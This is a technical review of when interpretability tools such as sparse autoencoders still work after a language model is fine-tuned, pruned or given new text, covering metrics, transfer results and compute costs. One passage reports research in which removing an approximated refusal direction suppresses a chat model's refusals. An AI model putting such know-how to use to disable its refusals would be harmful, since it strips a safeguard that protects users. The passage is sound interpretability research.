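# Updating interpretability tools for new data: fine-tuning or training from scratch

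## What the tools learn and what can change under them

Interpretability research examines the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output to learn how it gets from one to the other. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries, and a single entry rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network on many millions of activations to translate them into terms people can understand.

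An interpretability tool fits the activations it was trained on, which come from one model, one layer and one body of text. When developers release a new version of the model, or people use it on a different kind of text, the tool becomes less accurate. Its maintainer then has to decide whether to keep, adapt or replace it. That decision depends on what the tool has learned, what has changed, and how the maintainer measures the loss of accuracy.

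### The sparse autoencoder

Most published measurements of such updates concern the sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs are based on the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) showed on small models that a network with a single hidden layer can find interpretable directions from unlabeled activations.

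An SAE works in two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of weights, b_enc a vector of offsets, and σ a function that sets most of the values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few values that remain:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. A feature is one entry in that dictionary. It has a direction, which the decoder adds to the sum, and a rule for when it is active, which is stored in the matching row of W_enc. The dictionaries are large. *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an SAE for one layer of Llama-3-8B with 131,072 features and about a billion parameters.

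Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small on average over the training activations:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty S for using many features, and the number λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Early SAEs used the sum of the feature values as the penalty (the L1 penalty). Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that this also pushes down the values of features that ought to be active, which makes the reconstruction worse. Their alternative, JumpReLU, sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, leaves larger values alone, and penalises only the number of active features. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k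 largest values and drops the penalty.

The choice of σ affects how a misfit shows up later. A TopK SAE uses k features on any input, so unfamiliar activations can show up only as higher reconstruction error. An SAE with thresholds can also activate more features, so someone who tracks only the error will miss part of the change.

Because the loss is an average, a direction that rarely occurs in the training text contributes almost nothing to it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, most of them rare. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Real activations are not sums of random vectors, so these percentages may not carry over, but the mechanism probably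 does. This suggests that an old dictionary will be weakest on new text where concepts that were rare in its training text are common.

Two related tools come up less often. A transcoder has the same sparse form as an SAE, but it predicts the output of one of the model's processing blocks from that block's input. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled activations to detect one property, such as the language of a text.

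### Three changes that all go by the name of new data

The literature uses "new data" and "transfer" for three different events, and a result about one of them may not hold for the others.

The mildest change is running new text through the same model, for instance when an SAE trained on web pages is applied to medical notes. The model computes activations exactly as before, so a direction that represented a concept still represents it. Only the frequencies of concepts change, and the SAE's dictionary may have no entry for some concepts that now matter.

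When the model changes, the same sentence produces a different vector. This happens when a developer takes a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and trains it further into a chat model that follows instructions. Directions can move and vectors can grow longer or shorter, even on text that appeared many times in the SAE's training data. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, ran their main comparison on the Pile, a public text collection that had also been used to train the SAEs, so their headline result is about a changed model and provides little evidence about new text. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) examines another kind of changed model, a compressed copy of the original.

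One can also keep the model and text fixed and change the layer the tool reads. Ghilardi and colleagues did this by transferring SAEs between adjacent layers of Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model. The idea is plausible because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so adjacent layers have much in common. They wanted to train SAEs for a whole model with less compute, and their results don't show what happens when a developer retrains the model.

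In practice, these changes often happen together. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, including SAEs for the chat models. The team made the chat-model SAEs by fine-tuning the base-model SAEs on rollouts, which are text the chat model generated in answer to prompts. Both the model and the text differ from the original, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the effect comes from each.

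Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the model. They trained SAEs on six base models and tested each SAE on the base model with ordinary text, the base model with chat text, and the chat model with chat text. Switching to chat text added about 5 percentage points of unexplained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses), and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3, so the text mattered more than the model here. They did not test the chat model on ordinary text, so we can't tell whether changing the model would have the same effect there. The design is still a good template. To interpret any published figure, a reader needs to know which model, text and layer supplied the activations for training and which supplied them for the test.

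### The four options, and forgetting

The easiest option is to keep the tool as it is and accept some extra error. This requires no retraining and preserves every label people have given its features.

Fine-tuning the whole tool is a warm start. Training begins from the old weights and continues on new activations, and it can change every direction and activation rule. Features keep their numbers, so feature 512 of the new dictionary developed from feature 512 of the old one, but whether it still means the same thing needs to be checked.

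A more cautious choice is to freeze the tool's existing weights and train only added features on the new data. A residual SAE, for example, is a second, small SAE trained on what the frozen one misses. The old features keep their meaning because their weights don't change, but the dictionary gets larger.

Finally, one can train a new dictionary from scratch, starting from random weights. The new dictionary inherits nothing from the old one, so nobody knows which new feature, if any, corresponds to which old feature. Labels, thresholds and dashboards built on the old numbering become useless.

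Forgetting is the accuracy a tool loses on the original data when it is trained on new data. If unexplained variance on the original text rises from 20% to 26% after an update, the forgetting is 6 percentage points. Keeping the tool unchanged causes no forgetting, and fine-tuning the whole dictionary risks the most. A tool trained from scratch on new data alone has no earlier training to forget, but it may still do badly on the original text because it never trained on it, and the same measurement will show this.

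When the model itself has changed, testing a tool on the "original data" can mean two different tests, and a tool may pass one and fail the other. The first is to run the old text through the old model, which matters if the old model stays in service or if someone wants to compare the two versions. The second is to run the old text through the new model, which is the relevant test once the old model has been retired.

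### What the reconstruction metrics measure

Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of a trivial guess:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and E an average over tokens. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than answering every time with the mean. Unexplained variance is one minus this figure. Some evaluation code computes the ratio for each token first and then averages the ratios, which can give a different number for the same SAE. The choice hardly affects a comparison as long as both sides use it, so the figures before and after an update should come from the same code.

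A few unusual tokens can dominate the result. Kissane and colleagues found that under 1% of activations are many times longer than the rest, mostly on newlines and the token that marks the beginning of a text. They ran a base-model SAE on the chat version of Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Including these outliers lowered the explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2% and raised the mean squared error from 1,327 to 724,350. Papers differ in whether they drop such tokens, and the choice can affect the result more than the update being studied.

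Explained variance also means little without L0, the average number of features active per token, because an SAE can nearly always reconstruct better by activating more features per token. Gao and colleagues point out that errors at different dictionary widths can't be compared fairly either, because a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily. When a tool is frozen and new features are added, part of any gain therefore comes from the extra width. The proper comparison is a dictionary trained from scratch with the same total width and L0.

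None of these figures depends on what the model does with the activation afterwards, and errors of equal size can do very different harm. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reports that SAE errors in the residual stream shifted the model's next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size. Spliced loss measures the harm directly. One runs the model, replaces the activation at the SAE's layer with x̂, lets the later layers continue, and records the prediction loss. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The same quantity for the untouched model is the clean loss. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report the difference between the two losses alongside unexplained variance.

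Many papers convert the spliced loss into a normalised loss score, also under the names "loss recovered" and "cross-entropy loss score":

score = (zero-ablation loss − spliced loss) / (zero-ablation loss − clean loss)

Zero-ablation loss is the loss when zeros replace the whole activation. An SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0, and one that reconstructs the activation perfectly scores 1.

The figures of Kissane and colleagues for the chat version of Mistral-7B show the trouble with this scale. The clean loss is 1.70 and the zero-ablation loss 10.37. Suppose that an SAE gives a spliced loss of 2.00 (an invented figure). Its score is

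(10.37 − 2.00) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.37 / 8.67 ≈ 0.965

which sounds close to perfect. Yet the loss has gone up by 0.30, which means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct next token has fallen from about 18% to under 14%. The SAE that Kissane and colleagues trained on this chat model had a spliced loss of 1.78 and a score of about 0.99. The invented SAE does nearly four times as much damage, and its score is only two and a half points lower. Even a score of 0.90 would be compatible with a loss of 2.57, at which the typical probability of the correct token has dropped by more than half.

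The problem is the baseline, which sets the model's activations to zero. Mistral-7B chooses among 32,000 tokens, so a blind guess has a loss of ln(32,000), or 10.37, and the model does no better than that with its activations at zero. Almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, and Kissane and colleagues themselves call the baseline "very unrealistic". Gao and colleagues had the same problem with an SAE of 16 million features for GPT-4. Its score was 98.2%, but GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in had the loss of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer to report that compute equivalent, which is informative but requires knowing how loss falls with compute for the model family.

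The score is even harder to interpret when the text changes. On rollouts from the Mistral chat model, the clean loss is only 0.16, because a model predicts its own output easily. The base-model SAE tripled that loss to 0.49 and still scored 97.4%. On the users' prompts, which chat training does not teach a model to predict, the chat-model SAE scored 100.9%, as if the reconstruction were better than the original. Readers can learn very little from comparing such scores across different texts unless the clean and spliced losses are reported too.

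Ghilardi and colleagues use a baseline that suits updates better. They score the old SAE without fine-tuning as 0 and an SAE trained from scratch as 1, so a fine-tuned SAE's score is the fraction of the available improvement it has obtained. The score becomes unreliable when the old SAE is already nearly as good as a new one, because it is calculated by dividing by the difference between the two, which is then close to zero.

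Reconstruction metrics have the advantage of being steady. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard suite of SAE tests on SAEs that differed in a single training setting. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction metrics are the best available way to detect that an old tool no longer fits.

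They are much weaker as evidence that the features mean anything. In the experiment with artificial activations, the SAEs that had found 7 to 9% of the true directions still explained about 71% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations with some of their weights held at or near random values. These explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. That six-point gap is about as large as the one that chat text alone caused for the base-model SAEs in *Feature Drift*.

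## Testing whether the existing tool still works

A maintainer should test the old tool before doing any training, since none is needed if the tool still works. The test, which papers call zero-shot transfer, is to run the old SAE, with its weights unchanged, on activations from the new text or the new model. This takes little data. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on 800 million tokens but evaluated them on 50,000 to 100,000.

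### Running the test

As a baseline, the maintainer runs the old model on a sample of the original text that the SAE was not trained on, and records unexplained variance, L0, clean loss and spliced loss. The maintainer then repeats the measurements on the new activations with the same code. If both the text and the model have changed, three runs beyond the baseline are worth the small effort: new text through the old model, old text through the new model, and new text through the new model. The first two show the effect of each change separately, and the third matches the conditions under which people will use the tool.

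Added loss (spliced loss minus clean loss) is the right loss measure to compare, because clean loss varies with the text and the model. In SAEs that don't fix the number of active features, L0 helps diagnose a problem. A rise in L0 means that features are activating on inputs that would not have triggered them before, while a fall means that some features in the dictionary have stopped activating.

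Differences in activation scale can distort the comparison. Many teams divide activations by a constant before training to give them a fixed average length. If the new model's activations are longer overall, the old constant leaves them too long, and the SAE's thresholds and offsets no longer fit. It makes sense to run the test with both the old constant and one estimated from the new activations. If the new constant removes most of the extra error, the tool can use it without being retrained.

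When the model has changed, a check that takes even less compute, and doesn't need the SAE, is to run the same text through both models and compute the cosine similarity of their activations at each token. The similarity is 1 when the activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student project from 2024, tried this on two pairs of models. Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics problems had an average similarity of 0.96, and the SAE transferred. Gemma v1 2B, a small model from Google's first Gemma generation, had a similarity of only 0.67 to a version fine-tuned on Python code, and the SAE failed. Two cases can't establish a threshold, but a low similarity is a good reason to expect that the SAE won't transfer well.

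### Very large activations

A few very long activations distorted the Mistral figures in the previous section. Kissane and colleagues scaled Mistral-7B's activations to an average length of 64 and found that they exceeded 200 on 0.19% of tokens in the base model and 0.22% in the chat model. SAEs trained on either model reconstructed the other model's outliers very badly.

The outliers also changed position between the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. In the base version, all of them were the beginning-of-text token. In the chat version, only 29% were, and the other 71% were among the first ten positions. A filter that skips only the first token would therefore miss most of the chat model's outliers. It is safer to filter activations by length, state the threshold, and report results with and without the filtered tokens. If the tool has to work on every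 token, the unfiltered results are the relevant ones. Outliers alone may not justify training a new SAE, since Kissane and colleagues repaired the Mistral SAE by fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens.

Large activations can also make a bad SAE look good. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models and found that 70 to 99.9% of the activations' variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. The unexplained variance then splits into two parts:

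unexplained variance = w · U₁ + (1 − w) · U_rest

Here w is the share of the variance that lies along the main direction, U₁ is the fraction of that share the SAE misses, and U_rest is the fraction it misses of the remaining variance. SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so U₁ is close to zero. When w is near 1, the factor (1 − w) is also close to zero, so errors outside the main direction barely raise the total. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction, about 890 times the fraction they missed overall.

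In a before-and-after comparison, a large change can be hard to see in the total unexplained variance. If new text raised the share of variance the tool misses outside the main direction from 33% to 50%, the total would rise only from about 0.04% to 0.06%, and few people would notice.

Dropping the first token does not always help. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Removing the main direction from both the activations and the reconstructions, then recomputing the unexplained variance, is more dependable. Filtering by length also worked on Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs, where Delisle and Tan dropped the roughly 0.8% of activations that were many times longer than the median. Before filtering, the error outside the main direction was 92 to 220 times the total error. Afterwards it was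 within about 3% of the total error.

### From base models to chat models

Kissane and colleagues ran early transfer tests in 2024. For three pairs of models, they trained one SAE on a middle layer of the base model and one on a middle layer of the chat model, then swapped them. With outliers excluded, the base-model SAEs did well on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. When spliced into the Mistral chat model, the base-model SAE gave nearly the same loss as the SAE trained on that model, although it activated more features per token. Both SAEs reconstructed instructions and rollouts less well than ordinary text, which suggested that SAE performance depends on the text as well as the model.

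The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B. Kissane and colleagues traced this to the weights, which differed far more between the base and chat versions than is usual for a fine-tuned model. But *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) concluded that a public SAE for the base version of Gemma 2 2B does transfer to the chat version. The added loss was 0.863 on the base version and 0.886 on the chat version.

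The SAE still works in the sense that it is hardly worse on the chat model. But an added loss of 0.863 cuts the typical probability of the correct next token to 42% of its normal value, so this SAE damages both models badly. A transfer test only shows whether the change made the tool worse, so the baseline figures are also needed to judge whether it was good enough in the first place.

Galichin and colleagues ran a broader test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs at three depths in each base model, roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the layers. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token, and they trained it on 2 billion tokens of web text. For comparison, they trained SAEs on the chat models using a large collection of real conversations.

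Besides the rises in unexplained variance described in the previous section, Galichin and colleagues found that the base-model SAEs were about 9 percentage points worse at reconstruction than SAEs trained on the chat models. The gap would probably be larger with equal training, because the chat-model SAEs came out ahead in every setting despite being trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter of what the base-model SAEs got. Galichin and colleagues regard the result as effective transfer. Whether a maintainer should agree depends on how the SAEs will be used. It would also help to know how much the extra error disturbs the chat models' predictions, but the study measured only reconstruction.

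The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with almost no loss of accuracy in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the pretraining data of Qwen's base models, which would make the chat text and the chat model less novel. Work on massive activations suggests that the accuracy figures may instead be misleading. Galichin and colleagues excluded only the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, and in Qwen-2.5-7B a single direction dominates the variance even without the first token. Overall accuracy could therefore look stable even if the error in the other directions grew. Recomputing the Qwen results without the main direction would show whether this happened.

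Whether an SAE still works after fine-tuning may also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar test on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base version and on the instruction-tuned version had nearly the same effect when spliced into the instruction-tuned model at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At the deepest layer, the base-model SAE did noticeably worse. Most transfer tests have used middle layers, so a good result from one of them is weak evidence that a tool will still work on the last few layers.

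### Specialised, pruned and reinforcement-trained models

Chat training is only one of the ways in which developers change a model. The student project tested public SAEs on the mathematics and Python models, using about 256,000 tokens of each SAE's original training text and dropping outliers from the loss and variance figures:

| Model | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Added loss | Explained variance |
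|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83.4 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 90.2 | 1.94 | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Gemma v1 2B | 53.6 | 2.65 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 84.7 | 3.29 | 7.50 | 4.21 | −10.27 |

On the mathematics model, the SAE's explained variance fell by ten points, but the added loss hardly changed, evidently because most of the extra error was in parts of the activation that have little effect on the model's predictions. On the Python model, the SAE was useless. Its explained variance was −10.27, which means its squared error was more than eleven times that of always guessing the mean.

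Explained variance can track one SAE's performance through a change, but it is a poor guide to which of two SAEs on different models adds less to the loss. On the original models, the Gemma SAE explained 97% of the variance and added 0.51 to the loss, whereas the Mistral SAE explained 68% and added only 0.15.

This experiment does not show that SAEs fail after training on code but still work after training on mathematics. The SAE came from the base version of Gemma and the Python model from the chat version, so the change included the step from base to chat, where Kissane and colleagues had already seen transfer fail. The tests also used no code or mathematics as input, although people would use these models on such text.

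Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested public SAEs on pruned Gemma models. When half of Gemma 3's weights were removed with Wanda, which chooses weights by their size and the size of their inputs, unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4%. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7% and reduced L0, the average number of active features, from 11.4 to 4.5. The paper recommends keeping existing SAEs after moderate pruning with Wanda. That may be right, but the added loss is worth checking first. The error more than doubled, though from a very low starting point, and Delisle and Tan found that the share of variance public Gemma 3 SAEs miss outside the main direction is typically about twice the total figure. L0 is also worth recording, because removing the smallest weights cut it by more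 than half while explained variance stayed above 92%.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones, is now a routine part of training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of this training on mathematics problems. At a late layer, unexplained variance rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%. Of the features active in either the original or the final model, 72% were active in both. The changes grew towards the output, with the largest shift in any feature's average activation increasing from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27.

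These numbers are encouraging, but they don't come from a zero-shot test. Du and colleagues wanted one dictionary for all stages of training, so they trained their SAE on pooled activations from the original model and every saved version, including the last. An SAE trained before the reinforcement learning would probably have done worse. Their SAE also left more than half of the variance unexplained from the start, so it may miss much of what the training changed.

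Some methods already depend on the missing result. *SAEPO* (2026) describes a training method that uses SAE features to decide which tokens deserve credit for a reward. The SAE is trained before reinforcement learning begins and stays frozen while the model changes. Anyone using such a method could repeat the transfer test on saved versions of the model to see whether the features are still a sound basis for assigning credit.

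Evidence on reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, is mostly indirect. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) both use SAEs trained on the reasoning models' own activations, so they don't show how well an SAE from the base model would have done. The good results on chat models involved much shorter and more ordinary text, so a maintainer who wants to reuse a base model's SAE should test it on actual reasoning traces.

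### Why old dictionaries transfer

Researchers disagree about why these transfers work. Kissane and colleagues took their results as a sign that chat training barely changes the activations, so an old SAE receives almost the same inputs as before. Galichin and colleagues propose a different explanation, feature drift, in which fine-tuning leaves the model with much the same directions but changes when and how strongly it uses them. The old SAE would then still work because its dictionary already contains those directions.

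If the existing tool still works because the two models have similar activations, the same features should be active on the same tokens, and their existing labels should remain valid. Reconstruction should get worse wherever the activations diverge. If the tool works because the chat model reuses old directions in new contexts, reconstruction should stay accurate even there, but with different features active. A label written for the base model could then be wrong for the chat model even though every reconstruction metric is good.

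To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through both models of each pair and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were about 13% of tokens in the early and late layers and 17% in the middle ones. On these tokens they computed an Explained Ratio:

ER = MSE(x_chat, SAE(x_chat)) / MSE(x_chat, x_base)

MSE is the mean squared error between two vectors, and x_chat and x_base are the activations of the two models on the same token. A ratio below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE was capturing something specific to the chat model. The Intersection Ratio compares the features that are active in the two models:

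IR = (features active in both) / (features active in either)

This ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE activates 100 features per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

Both results are consistent with feature drift, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length, and it grows as the similarity falls. Galichin and colleagues selected tokens with a similarity below 0.9, which ensured that the denominator of the Explained Ratio was large. Any SAE that misses 10 to 15% of the squared length would score below 1 on such tokens. It would not need the right features to do so, since Korznikov and colleagues got good reconstructions from SAEs with partly random weights.

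The Intersection Ratio needs a reference value from tokens on which the two activations barely differ. A small shift can change which features rank in the top 100, so some of those features would change even if the model used every direction as before.

The refusal case study is more convincing. Base models don't reliably decline harmful requests, and chat training teaches them to. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls this behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 base-SAE features that responded most specifically to harmful instructions in the chat model and combined their directions to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations suppressed refusals about as effectively as removing the real direction. Adding it made the model refuse roughly half of a set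 of harmless requests. When they selected features by their activity in the base model instead, only five of the 64 were the same, and the combination had much less effect. The base SAE already contained directions that matter for refusal, but the features that responded most specifically to harmful instructions were mostly different in the chat model.

Results from other kinds of training are similar. Du and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the boundaries between steps. When they added those features' directions to the original model's activations, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, about the same share as after reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues (2025), cited by Galichin and colleagues, found that base models already contain a direction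 for backtracking in an argument and that reasoning training amplifies it.

Similarity still explains a lot. Even at the middle depth, about 83% of tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, which largely explains a good average. Similarity also accounts for the failures on Gemma v1, where the weights and activations had changed substantially. Individual features in the student project fit this explanation too. On Mistral, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the original and the mathematics model was 0.96. On Gemma it was 0.39, although about a tenth of the features still had correlations above 0.8.

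Both explanations can be true. Similar activations probably account for most of the good averages, while reuse in new contexts matters on a minority of tokens. Those may well include the tokens where the new training changed the model's behaviour, which are often the ones people want to interpret. A good transfer result is therefore a reason to keep the dictionary, but the labels of important features still need checking on text from the new model.

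### What the test can miss

All the metrics in the test are averages over tokens, so they can miss a concept that matters a great deal to the user but appears on very few tokens. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a thousand and accounts for 5% of the variance on that token. An SAE with no feature for it would lose 0.005 percentage points of explained variance. If the omission also raised the loss by 1.0 on each of those tokens, the average added loss would rise by 0.001. Both changes are far too small to stand out in a normal test.

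Refusal is an important concept that an existing SAE may capture only partly. Galichin and colleagues approximated the refusal direction with 64 features, but the result had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the real direction. The square of 0.51 is 0.26, so about three quarters of the direction's squared length was missing. More features might have recovered some of the rest. The approximation was good enough to control refusal, but it would be less reliable for a monitor that has to recognise refusal from a few features. Kissane and colleagues found that base-model SAEs trained on chat text could approximate the direction, which suggests that the gap comes partly from the SAE's training text.

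An SAE can also appear to have a feature for a concept when it doesn't. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for features more active on reasoning traces than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few tokens associated with each candidate into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became active, which means they were responding largely to particular tokens. Someone who runs a base-model SAE on a reasoning model could easily find such features, see good reconstruction, and conclude that the old SAE covers reasoning.

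To test directly for a missing concept, the maintainer collects new text that contains the concept and similar text that doesn't, and computes the difference between the two sets' mean activations. The maintainer then repeats the calculation on the SAE's reconstructions of those activations. If the second difference vector is much shorter or points in a different direction, the SAE is losing the concept, regardless of its average explained variance. A few hundred examples may be enough for a common concept. The similar text should match the vocabulary and format of the text with the concept, or the comparison will mostly measure how well the SAE reconstructs vocabulary and format.

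## Counting the cost of each option

If the old tool fails the test, the maintainer has to compare what the other options cost. Papers usually compare training token counts, which are a good guide to compute but leave out storage, trial runs and feature labelling. Not all of those costs fall when the token count does.

### What the maintainer pays for

An update starts with text. If people will use the tool on a chat model's answers, the team may first have to generate rollouts. It then runs the model over the text to collect activations, stores them or passes them straight to the SAE, and trains the SAE, perhaps several times with different settings. Afterwards it evaluates the result and labels the features. A warm start cuts some of these costs a lot and others not at all:

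| Cost | Depends mainly on | Does a warm start reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | Number of tokens | Yes, in proportion |
| Running the model to read activations | Number of tokens, depth of the layer | Yes, in proportion |
| Storing activations | Number of different tokens, precision | Yes, in proportion |
| Training the SAE | Number of tokens, number of weights | Yes, though time falls less than compute |
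| GPU memory during training | Number of weights | No |
| Trying out settings | Number of runs | Only if the old settings still work |
| Evaluation | Size of the test set | No |
| Labelling | Number of features | Only for features that keep their meaning |

### One SAE for a 7B model

The estimates below are calculated from the token counts in Kissane and colleagues' Mistral-7B experiment, not measured. Training a chat-model SAE from scratch took 800 million tokens, in batches of 4,096. Fine-tuning the base-model SAE to a similar reconstruction quality took 5 million tokens, in batches of 256.

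The example assumes activations with 4,096 entries, a dictionary of 131,072 features, and a layer halfway through the model. The encoder and decoder each have 4,096 × 131,072 weights, so the SAE has about 1.07 billion. The usual rule, which *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) also follows, is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. That gives 6.4 billion FLOP (GFLOP) per token. This slightly overestimates the compute for an SAE, because training doesn't need gradients for the input activations.

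*PULSE* (2026) estimates that a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. Reading the middle layer requires running only the first half of the model, about 3.6 billion parameters, which adds roughly 7 GFLOP per token.

| | From scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 800 million | 5 million |
| Reading activations | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Training the SAE | 5.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
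| Total compute | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Gradient steps | 195,000 | 19,500 |
| Storage at 32 bits per number | 13 TB | 82 GB |

The warm start cuts both token count and compute 160-fold compared with training from scratch. Assuming a GPU sustains 100 trillion operations per second, training from scratch takes about 30 hours and the warm start about 11 minutes.

The number of gradient steps falls only tenfold, because the warm start used much smaller batches. Smaller batches add time because every step updates all 1.07 billion weights, whatever the batch size. With Adam, the usual optimiser, one update at 32-bit precision moves about 30 GB through the GPU's memory, which takes around 15 milliseconds at 2 TB per second. That adds five minutes to the warm start's 11-minute run of 19,500 steps, and 49 minutes to the 30-hour run of 195,000 steps from scratch. The saving in time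 is therefore closer to 115-fold. Larger batches would reduce this overhead, but at 4,096 tokens per batch the warm start would have only about 1,200 steps to change the weights. Kissane and colleagues didn't tune these settings, so the best compromise is unknown.

Rollouts roughly double the compute needed for both options, because generating each token requires running the whole model, which takes about 14 GFLOP. The time can more than double, since the model generates tokens one at a time, which uses the GPU less efficiently than reading finished text. A team can skip the separate reading pass if its generation code records the activations.

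Keeping the old SAE requires only a test. Measuring clean and spliced loss on 100,000 tokens takes two full passes through the model and one through the SAE, or about half a minute on the same GPU. A residual SAE with 8,192 new features has only 67 million weights to train, but the frozen SAE still has to run on every token to compute what it misses. The total is about 9.5 GFLOP per token, compared with 13.4 for fine-tuning everything. Training the residual SAE also needs much less memory, because the optimiser stores no state for the frozen weights. However, anyone who uses the tool afterwards has to run both SAEs.

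### How many activations to collect and store

The 800 million tokens in the example do not all need to be unique. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, fixed the total amount of training and varied the number of unique activations, repeating the smaller sets several times. On the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an SAE with 128,000 features trained on 640 million tokens in total needed 80 to 160 million unique activations to come within half a percentage point of the best explained variance. SAEs with 16,000 or 32,000 features needed fewer, but one with 64,000 needed as many as the 128,000-feature SAE.

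If this holds for Mistral, a team training from scratch could collect 160 million activations and use each five times. Storage would fall from 13 TB to 2.6 TB, and total compute would fall by about 40%. Training from scratch would then take about 94 times as much compute as the warm start, instead of 160 times.

The number of activations required also depends on the text. For a dictionary of 32,000 features, Koriagin and colleagues needed 80 million unique activations from mathematical writing but 40 million from Python code. They trained every SAE from scratch, so their results don't show how many activations a warm start needs.

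Their argument about rare features applies to warm starts, though. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance that it never appears among U tokens is (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens has a 61% chance of being absent from a random sample of 5 million, and repeating that sample will not add it. A sample of 160 million will almost certainly contain it. In real text, a rare topic tends to be concentrated in a few documents, so tokens are not independent and the feature is more likely to be absent. A maintainer who cares about a rare concept should therefore add text about it to a small fine-tuning set, which takes far fewer resources than collecting more random text.

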